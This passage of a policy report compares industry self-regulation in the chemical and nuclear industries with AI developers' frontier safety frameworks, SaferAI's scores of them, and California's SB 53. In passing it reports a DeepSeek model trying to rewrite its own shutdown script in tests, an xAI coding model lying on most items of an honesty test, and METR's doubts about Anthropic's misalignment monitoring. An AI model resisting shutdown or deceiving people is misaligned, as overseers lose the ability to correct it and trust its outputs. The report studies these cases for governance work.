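The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction.

They again had to correct for selection, because members' plants had more accidents than other plants (1.59 a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12). This time they used the share of a company's toxic emissions that fell under strict federal air-pollution rules. A company that has to cut those emissions anyway gives up little by joining, but equipment that cleans the air leaving a plant should not affect whether a worker falls or a tank explodes.

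The 69% figure is probably too high. In their slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the code, almost four times the actual rate at non-members. That is a big gap, even though members' plants were larger and more hazardous. The result is also significant only at the 10% level, and there was no significant effect on fatal accidents. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the code, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. That would still be a cut of roughly 30%, a good result for a code with no penalties.

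They suggest that the code reduced accidents but not pollution because preventing accidents cost companies less and saved them more. An accident brings lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can often prevent one by being more careful. The code encouraged this by making chief executives sign reports and face their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution often means rebuilding part of a plant, and many of the chemicals were unregulated, so cutting them might save the company nothing. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, but it fits the theory of free riding well, because a company has no reason to free ride on work that pays for itself.

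### What outside audits added

King and Lenox thought self-regulation might need penalties from "informed outsiders", and were hopeful about the association's plans for independent checks. From 2005, members had to get third-party certification. Accredited auditors visited each company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company had to renew its certificate every three years (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, conference draft).

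The new rule allowed a fairly clean test, which was to compare the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at non-members. If audits worked, members' emissions should have fallen more. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) made this comparison for 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) did the same for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on their likelihood or severity.

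So the audits did not improve the code's poor record on pollution. The accident result is less informative, because serious accidents are so rare that a modest improvement could go undetected. It is also consistent with the earlier finding that membership reduced accidents, because it concerns only the additional effect of certification.

One likely reason for the disappointing results is that auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, and a company can have such a system and still pollute heavily. Another is that the law increasingly required the same things as the code. According to the 2013 draft, laws and regulations covered 13% of the code's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. Non-members therefore had to do most of what members did, so certification could add less. This second reason would apply less to AI, where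 the law still requires much less of most companies.

Chemical companies had reason to keep the Responsible Care code even if it did nothing about pollution, because half its purpose was to protect the industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other chemical companies after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had set up a body to regulate itself. An industry can therefore be satisfied with a code that does little for the people living near its plants.

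### ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is an environmental management standard from the international body that co-wrote ISO/IEC 42001. A certified site must have an environmental policy, targets and regular audits, but the standard sets no limits on pollution.

Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, compared facilities with and without ISO 14001 certification and found no significant difference in environmental performance overall. When they separated the certified facilities by how well they had implemented the standard, only the good implementers did better than uncertified facilities. Such variation in implementation seems to be common. *Why do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?*, a survey of all US certificate holders, found that facilities put the standard into practice in very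 different ways.

Good implementation may not have *caused* the better results, since a well-run factory might have been just as clean without the standard.

Other researchers have reached more favourable conclusions. The draft by Vidovic and colleagues reviews several early studies that credited ISO 14001 with large reductions in waste, though some relied on questionnaires in which the managers who had chosen certification judged its effects. Two more careful studies, one by Potoski and Prakash and the other by Toffel, followed facilities over time and also found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than others. King and colleagues found no link between certification and lower emissions. The average effect is therefore still in dispute, and may well be positive but small.

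Pressure from customers may explain why some certified companies implement a standard more thoroughly than others. Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, surveyed 172 certified suppliers in China about ISO 9000, a similar standard for quality management. Suppliers chose how thoroughly to comply, and they complied more fully when their customers monitored them and when they expected customers to penalise them for not complying. Careful suppliers may simply attract demanding customers, but the result makes sense, because a customer who asks only for the certificate gives the supplier no reason to do more than get one.

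### The nuclear industry's inspectors

The best argument that self-regulation can work comes from American nuclear power. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the utilities that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A panel appointed by President Carter had recommended this, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The sociologist Joseph Rees, who wrote about INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), considered it a surprising success. His title comes from INPO's founding chairman, who said that after the accident each company operating a reactor was "a hostage of each other licensee".

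The main difference between INPO and Responsible Care is that INPO inspects its members' plants. Around 2011 it was visiting 66 sites every two years, covering 104 reactors that belonged to 26 utilities, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Its teams include people on loan from other utilities, who know how a well-run control room operates. They give the plant a numerical grade and report to its chief executive in person. INPO keeps the grades confidential, which makes it easier for staff to be honest with the inspectors. But it also brings the chief executives together, so the head of a badly run plant has to face people whose own businesses depend on that plant. A poor assessment can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

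The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can shut down a reactor, backs up INPO. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO needs the threat of a shutdown because finding a problem is not enough to fix it. According to a chronology by the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert, INPO's evaluators found "clear evidence of declining performance" at the Peach Bottom plant in December 1984 and described the problems as longstanding. In 1985 a federal inspector saw an operator there dozing at the controls.

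INPO still has a high reputation. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, describing INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". It also cites 1998 MIT research that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. The United States has had no reactor accident like Three Mile Island since INPO began.

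But the evidence that INPO *caused* the improvement is weaker than the evidence about Responsible Care. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger make the same point about self-regulation in concentrated industries generally, where almost every firm joins at once and researchers cannot separate the programme's effect from that of other changes. Much else changed after Three Mile Island, including federal regulation. Meltdowns are also so rare that several decades without one don't prove much. INPO's own head of industry strategy, in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), gives the utilities "the bulk of the credit".

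Nieh's praise also warrants caution. The NRC plans to inspect power plants less, and Nieh has defended the plan by arguing that the industry's own safety culture is extremely robust. If INPO works partly because companies fear the regulator, then reducing regulation because of INPO's success could make INPO less effective.

INPO is probably still a real success, because its method addresses the reasons Responsible Care did so little to reduce pollution. Inspectors make it hard for a member to claim to follow the code without doing so, and a member that ignores the inspectors has reason to fear the regulator.

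### Could AI companies build something similar?

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw lessons from nuclear power and aviation for AI industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. They argue that voluntary initiatives can be important in making frontier AI safer, because developers have much of the expertise.

AI developers share some of the conditions that helped INPO. There are few developers, whereas King and Lenox's data covered about 1,500 chemical companies. The developers' reputations are also probably linked, since a disaster caused by one company's model would make the public and governments more suspicious of the others. Nobody seems to have measured this link for AI, but the chemical and nuclear industries both discovered theirs only after a disaster.

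The biggest difference is competition. Regulation protected nuclear utilities from much of it, so a utility could usually show its problems to an engineer from another company without losing customers. An AI developer that let a rival's staff examine its unreleased models would give away valuable secrets. The oil industry had the same worry when a presidential commission cited INPO as a model after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. Oil & Gas Journal warned that companies would fear exposing proprietary information, that collective action by executives could break antitrust law, and that drilling technology varied so much that there could be more than one right way to complete a well. AI companies could avoid exposing secrets to rivals by using inspectors who work for none of them, though those inspectors would know less about how the models were built.

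AI developers also have much less to fear from a regulator. A nuclear plant cannot run without the government's permission, as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports, but a developer does not generally need an operating licence for a new model. US nuclear operators also have a direct financial reason to care how the others run their plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which Reddy describes in a blog post on insurance and AI, if one operator has a major accident whose costs exceed its private insurance, all the others have to contribute. AI developers have no similar arrangement.

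Evidence from the chemical industry suggests that a voluntary code would do more about AI risks that are expensive for the developer than about those that fall mainly on others. In nuclear power, Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs a plant roughly $10 million, so much of what INPO recommends for safety also saves money. An AI developer similarly loses a great deal if someone steals its most valuable model. One of the compliance schemes that RAND, a research organisation, sketches for AI security is an industry consortium that certifies companies. But testing whether a model can help with biological weapons costs the developer money and may delay a release, and the main beneficiaries are people who never bought the product.

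Even the nuclear industry is having trouble extending INPO's system to new companies. Camacho reports that of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later, and an adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before knowing what the NRC would require. They may have good reasons to wait, since many have never built a reactor and INPO designed its methods around large conventional ones. But an AI industry body would face the same difficulty more often, because new developers can appear quickly and the most careless would have the least interest in joining.

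### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is worth

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001 have fewer AI failures than similar uncertified ones. The best available guide is the research on ISO 14001 and on Responsible Care after 2005, because auditors there also certify a management system and not its results. That research suggests that the average effect of certification will be small or hard to detect, and that certified organisations will differ a lot from each other.

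Researchers studying the certificate would have to correct for selection, because organisations that get certified early probably already have compliance staff and some AI governance. They would also need data on outcomes. King and Lenox could study the chemical industry only because the law required plants to report their emissions, and they warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. There is no equivalent record for AI that covers wrongly refused loans or leaked customer data at both certified and uncertified companies.

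A bank that buys AI software from a certified supplier can check on the supplier, as the more demanding customers in Christmann and Taylor's survey did. An organisation decides which of its activities its management system covers, so the bank should first make sure that the certificate includes the product it is buying. It can then ask to see the risk assessment for that product, and ask what the last internal audit found wrong and what the supplier changed as a result. If the supplier has no answer to the last question, the bank can learn very little about the software from the certificate.

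## What have AI developers taken over from one another's safety frameworks?

Each AI developer writes its own frontier safety framework, whereas Responsible Care gave all its members the same code. Anyone can therefore compare the frameworks to see which parts the companies borrowed from one another and which they left out.

### From one policy to at least thirteen

METR proposed frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024, a few days before an international AI summit in Seoul. At the summit, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more made the same promise later.

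Developers had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. Meta published its framework that month and xAI published a draft, so the deadline probably helped. By December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

Ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments had clearly kept their promise to publish a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR also did not count IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, or Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

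On 3 December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had not signed at Seoul, published a risk policy, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). That makes at least thirteen frameworks, and some of the six may have published theirs since METR made its list.

Companies have meanwhile kept signing pledges. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Mistral joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in promising shutdown mechanisms for AI. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the pledge has no means of enforcement.

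### How the ideas spread

Much of the borrowing went through outside organisations. METR has written example frameworks, including one for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier, and offers to help developers with their own frameworks. It describes the examples as illustrations, not recommendations. SaferAI, a French research organisation, helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's policy uses categories of unacceptable risk from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. DeepSeek therefore had a Chinese template and did not need to copy an American competitor.

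Evaluators can also pass on methods that never appear in a published framework. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. This resembles INPO's inspections of nuclear plants, except that METR's assessors don't work for a competitor and have no regulator backing them.

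The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a brief in November 2024 on what a framework should contain. Amazon and Anthropic say in their frameworks that they will use the Forum to share information about threats.

Staff who change jobs are a fourth channel, perhaps the best one for the background knowledge that Szulanski found so important in transfers between departments. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky wrote about capability thresholds at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, before joining Anthropic and co-writing one of its risk reports. But these are anecdotes, and nobody seems to have traced how much of any framework arrived this way.

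It is usually impossible to tell which channel a particular clause came through. Naver, for example, tests its models every three months or whenever their performance has increased sixfold. Anthropic's framework also combined a fixed interval with a measure of growth, so Naver may have adapted that rule, but it could equally have got the idea from METR or from a conversation in Seoul.

### What companies copied

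METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it |
| --- | --- |
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A plan for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
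| An intention to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

Nearly every company includes security in its safety framework because anyone who steals a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

The frameworks also cover similar risks. Eleven of the twelve mention biological weapons, and some describe the danger in almost the same way. Anthropic's threshold concerned help for people with "basic technical backgrounds", OpenAI's concerns "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and G42's concerns someone with introductory biology experience. The frameworks agree less on other risks. For instance, six cover AI that automates AI research.

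Companies have taken the idea of a catastrophe from one another, but they don't agree on how much harm counts as one. xAI's framework refers to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or badly injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Most other companies give no figure.

Some departures from the common pattern make sense. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, concentrates on malware and discriminatory outputs. It says it left out AI systems acting autonomously because research on them is still too immature to show how likely they are to cause real harm. One can disagree with this reasoning, but Cohere was at least open about it.

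DeepSeek's policy is a better example of adaptation. DeepSeek lets anyone download the weights of its models, so it can't withdraw a model after release, and the filters on its own servers don't protect people from a copy running elsewhere. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek will therefore turn those filters off when it tests any model whose weights it plans to release. An ethics committee must also approve the release if the model equals or outperforms the best downloadable model in any risk area. About a week earlier, according to ChinaTechNews, Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without filters and 12% with them. A developer that copied a competitor's framework word for word would have tested the model with filters, where the rate was lower.

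### SaferAI's scores

METR recorded only whether each element was present. To find out how much the companies had committed to, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the same twelve frameworks against 65 criteria for SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They derived the criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings. *Identification* covers how a company finds risks, *analysis* covers how much risk it accepts and how it measures risk, *treatment* covers its safeguards, and *governance* covers who decides and who checks.

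Each criterion has a checklist and a score from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (fulfilled to the highest possible standard). A company scores lower for writing that it "may" do something than for writing that it will. One researcher scored the first three headings and another scored governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
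| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
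| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| *Median* | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| *Peer ceiling* | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

METR found conditions for halting in most of the frameworks, but in these scores no company got above 50% for its policy on pausing when safeguards fall short, usually because the policy was hedged. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" under certain conditions.

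On some criteria, almost every company did badly. Nine companies scored zero on committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified, and the other three scored at most 10%. No company defined its acceptable level of risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity, or set a proper numerical standard for its safeguards, such as the share of attempts to get round them that may succeed. The median score for measures against losing control of an AI system was 6%.

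### The peer ceiling and governance

The "peer ceiling" of 54% in the table is the score an imaginary company would get if it copied the best available clause on every criterion. Stelling and colleagues calculated it by taking the highest score any of the twelve companies got on each of the 65 criteria and combining those scores using the normal weights.

A ceiling calculated like this is higher when companies are good at different things. Suppose there were only two companies and two equally important criteria. If one company scored 90% and 0%, and the other 0% and 90%, each would average 45% but the ceiling would be 90%. If both scored 90% and 0%, the ceiling would be only 45%, because neither could learn anything from the other.

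Governance is closer to the first case. G42 scored 90% for its management committee for AI risk, while nine companies scored zero on that criterion. Anthropic was the only company to describe a dedicated risk executive in any detail, and scored 75%. OpenAI scored 90% for a group that advises its leaders on safety. OpenAI and Naver both scored 90% for board oversight, and Microsoft led on internal audit with 50%. A company with all of these would do very well, but most have one or two, so the governance ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%, a gap of 55 percentage points and the widest of the four.

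The gap for risk analysis is only 22 points because the companies mostly fail in the same places. Stelling and colleagues suggest that these shared failures arise because nobody may yet know how to set a sound limit on catastrophic AI risk. Governance looks more like a problem of adopting existing practices, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and internal auditors, which an AI company could copy.

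AI companies have adopted thresholds more readily than governance roles, although the Seoul commitments told signatories to set thresholds and to assign roles and responsibilities. The most likely reason is that a threshold doesn't constrain a company until a model reaches it, while a risk officer with a veto takes power from other executives immediately. English intensive care units similarly took up data collection more readily than the nurse's right to stop a doctor. But some companies may have good governance that they haven't written down. Google DeepMind (12%) and Meta (15%) score below the median, although both belong to large corporations that certainly have auditors.

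The ceiling is probably somewhat too high, because taking the best of twelve scores on every criterion favours scores where the scorer was generous. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, and G42 has several of the best governance scores, so part of the ceiling may reflect SaferAI's advice. G42 also doesn't build the most capable models, so it may be under less pressure to carry out its promises, which would make ambitious ones easier to publish. Stelling and colleagues raise this possibility about such companies in general. They don't claim that a practice that works at one company would work at another.

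### What the scores leave out

The scores measure what companies write rather than what they do, so a careless company that writes a lot can outscore a careful one that writes little. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. A company can also score well for having thresholds even if it has set them too high to catch anything.

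The benchmark is deliberately demanding. Nuclear power and aviation developed their practices over decades, so a low score doesn't mean a company is unusually careless for its field. Small differences in rank don't mean much, because they depend on what the scorers assess. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which considers much more than frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

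The scores are also getting old, as they cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It still found that these frameworks had "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear decision authority. The totals would probably be higher today, but the main weaknesses remained in July 2026.

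In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a safety accord with the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan that focuses on independent audits and internal controls, which SaferAI found most frameworks lacked. The accord is voluntary, like the Seoul commitments, and it is too early to know whether the signatories will do more to fulfil it.

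### Adaptation or retreat?

Companies revise their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, which was current in November 2026. Five of the nine date from 2026. Frequent revision is welcome in a new field, but some of the changes weakened commitments.

xAI's draft of February 2025 committed the company to having outside experts test its safeguards. The final version, in August, says only that xAI may show such experts unredacted documents. The draft also said that xAI would notify law enforcement immediately of an imminent serious threat, and the final version says that it may.

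Google DeepMind's changes were more mixed, making its framework vaguer but also broader. Version 2.0 used a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress to illustrate one threshold for AI-driven research, and it named three internal councils that could review decisions. Version 3.0, from September 2025, instead compares progress with unspecified "historical rates" and refers to an "appropriate governance function". It also added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

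OpenAI's later framework also leaves out an earlier commitment to search for new categories of risk. The first version included a dedicated effort to do this, on the grounds that its list of risks was almost certainly incomplete. Finding new categories of risk is now one of the industry's weakest areas.

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic, by contrast, explained at length why version 3.0 of its framework, released in February 2026, removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. One argument for greater flexibility is that rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk. This is plausible because staff have a reason to find fault with a test if a bad result would force the company to stop work. The Future of Life Institute still recommended that Anthropic reverse the change.

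Explaining a revision makes it easier to judge, but removing a promise to stop is still a retreat because it gives outsiders less to hold Anthropic to. Calling the change an adaptation would be fairer if something else did the same job. Anthropic published its first Risk Report in the same month, and outsiders have learned more about its conduct from these long assessments of its own models than from the old policy. But the reports don't oblige Anthropic to stop, so they replace only part of what it gave up.

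xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, between its draft and final frameworks. The model scored above the draft's specific thresholds in tests of hacking ability, and the final version no longer contained those thresholds. The timing also suggests, but doesn't prove, that xAI removed them to avoid the consequences. If xAI had simply found the thresholds to be poorly chosen, it could have said so and published better ones.

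Revisions to a threshold are hardest to judge when the company's models are approaching it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the changes to its policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. This is the sort of change log that Stelling and colleagues wanted. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. A company learns most about whether a threshold makes sense when a model gets close to it, but that is also when the company has the strongest motive to move it. Outsiders can't tell from the text alone whether a revision reflects what the company learned or that motive. They need to see the test results, and preferably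 what the company would have had to do under the old wording.

### Anthropic's documents and its practice

Anthropic scored highest in SaferAI's assessment, and outsiders have examined its practice more closely than most other companies'. The best evidence is a series of reviews by METR.

In August 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that its models might pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its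 methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic, whose framework scored highest, illustrates the difference between following a framework and reducing risk. It did the assessment, published it and let an outsider criticise it. But according to METR, the risk was low for a reason that will not last, since the models are becoming more capable.

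Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They read the internal version of the report but did not investigate the company independently. Anthropic could also veto publication or redact any part of the review. It did neither, and METR changed only minor points after Anthropic's comments, but readers had to rely on Anthropic not to use these powers. SaferAI had given all twelve companies a score of zero for committing not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish. METR expects its future work with Anthropic to be on different terms.

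METR has also disagreed with Anthropic about automated research, in which AI systems do the work of scientists and engineers. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. In its November review of the August report, METR accepted that the risk had been low but doubted that the models were still below the early warning threshold. Both organisations used the same threshold and had a great deal of non-public data, but they could not confidently agree on whether the models had crossed it. A company that copied this threshold would face the same uncertainty with less data and fewer experts.

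Sometimes staff fail to notice that a safeguard isn't working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on cybersecurity, reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Because of the gap, Anthropic retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The framework's text was the same before and after the discovery, so assessing documents could not have revealed the problem.

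These problems are public because Anthropic reported them or gave METR access. A company that publishes no risk report will look better in a comparison of known failures, so these problems don't show that Anthropic follows its framework less well than other developers follow theirs.

### Should frameworks start out vague?

Defenders of the frameworks can reply that critics treat them as contracts, when companies wrote them to help themselves learn. Stelling and colleagues say that flexible wording may be appropriate if a framework is meant to guide experiments inside the company, and that it is a problem mainly for people who want to hold the company to account. They conclude that current frameworks are better suited to guiding experiments than to accountability.

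*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the danger that Anthropic's models might act against the company's interests. Anthropic produced it as practice for obligations that its policy might impose later, and published it alongside an internal review and one by METR. The later Risk Reports could build on this trial run.

The science of measuring AI risk is also immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies don't yet make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. If Cotra is right, a company that put a precise number in its framework today might be claiming to know something it doesn't. It would do more good by publishing its evidence so that others can help work out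 the right number.

This is a strong defence of vague thresholds, but precision is sometimes possible. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself is met when a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months. The number may be wrong, but people can argue about it and correct it. If frameworks are for learning, they should get more precise as companies learn, but some revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind made their frameworks less precise.

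The defence is much weaker for governance. A company doesn't need new science to decide who can stop a release, or to have someone outside the launch team check that the tests took place. A framework is also becoming harder to treat as a private experiment, because California and the European Union have begun to attach legal duties to what companies write. A developer writing its first framework now could reasonably leave some thresholds rough and say when it will revisit them, but it should already be able to name the person who can stop a release.

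## What changes when the law requires a framework?

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to write and follow their own frontier safety frameworks, though it does not set a standard for how safe a model must be. A developer that breaks its framework now risks a fine as well as the criticism it would face for breaking a voluntary promise.

### What SB 53 requires

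The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a framework only from large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a frontier model and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A smaller company with a frontier model must report serious incidents and publish some basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses, but it doesn't have to publish a risk assessment.

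The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, internal governance, and risks from models the developer uses only internally. The developer must also explain how it incorporates national and international standards, which could give documents like the NIST AI RMF some influence over companies that would otherwise ignore them.

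The law only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject. On a literal reading, the developer has to explain its approach to outside testing but doesn't have to arrange any. It also chooses its own thresholds.

Other duties are more concrete. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under this rule, xAI and Google DeepMind would have had to give reasons for the 2025 revisions that SaferAI's researchers found unexplained, although the law doesn't require the reasons to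 be sound.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a company may not have to tell the state that its best model was stolen. An incident also counts if it causes harm the law calls catastrophic, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage.

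The whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents when they report a serious danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. If one of them shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Older state law still protects other staff who report a violation. But SB 53 sets so few safety standards that many dangerous things remain legal, and it doesn't protect an engineer outside the safety team who reports one of them.

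The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue. Breaking one's own framework is explicitly a violation.

### Why a lawyer might prefer a vague framework

In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for the watchdog group the Midas Project. xAI argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* presented the episode as a warning to xAI about SB 53, a California law that Governor Gavin Newsom had just signed.

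Outsiders could show that xAI had broken its rule because the rule contained a number. They couldn't have done so if xAI had written only that it would "take honesty into account". Breaking the precise rule can lead to a fine under SB 53, which the vague wording would almost certainly prevent. The law therefore penalises a company for failing to meet a demanding commitment but not for declining to make one.

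The size of the fine complicates this argument. Gallagher points out that $1 million does little to deter a company like OpenAI, which was valued at $730 billion, from breaking its promises. A fine that small would also give a company little reason to avoid making them. Companies probably worry more about a public finding that they broke a safety law, which could drive away customers and help anyone who sues them after an accident.

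Anthropic's response fits the theory. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the new law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no required safeguards for each tier. Anthropic had publicly endorsed SB 53, so hostility to regulation does not by itself explain this response.

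The law doesn't explain everything that happened next. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, the commitment was in its voluntary document, which the company had already separated from its legal duties. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave competition as the reason. The law still partly covers the voluntary document, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. A company can therefore keep its legal document vague and make ambitious promises elsewhere, but it risks breaking the law if it lies about having kept them.

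### Disputes over OpenAI's wording

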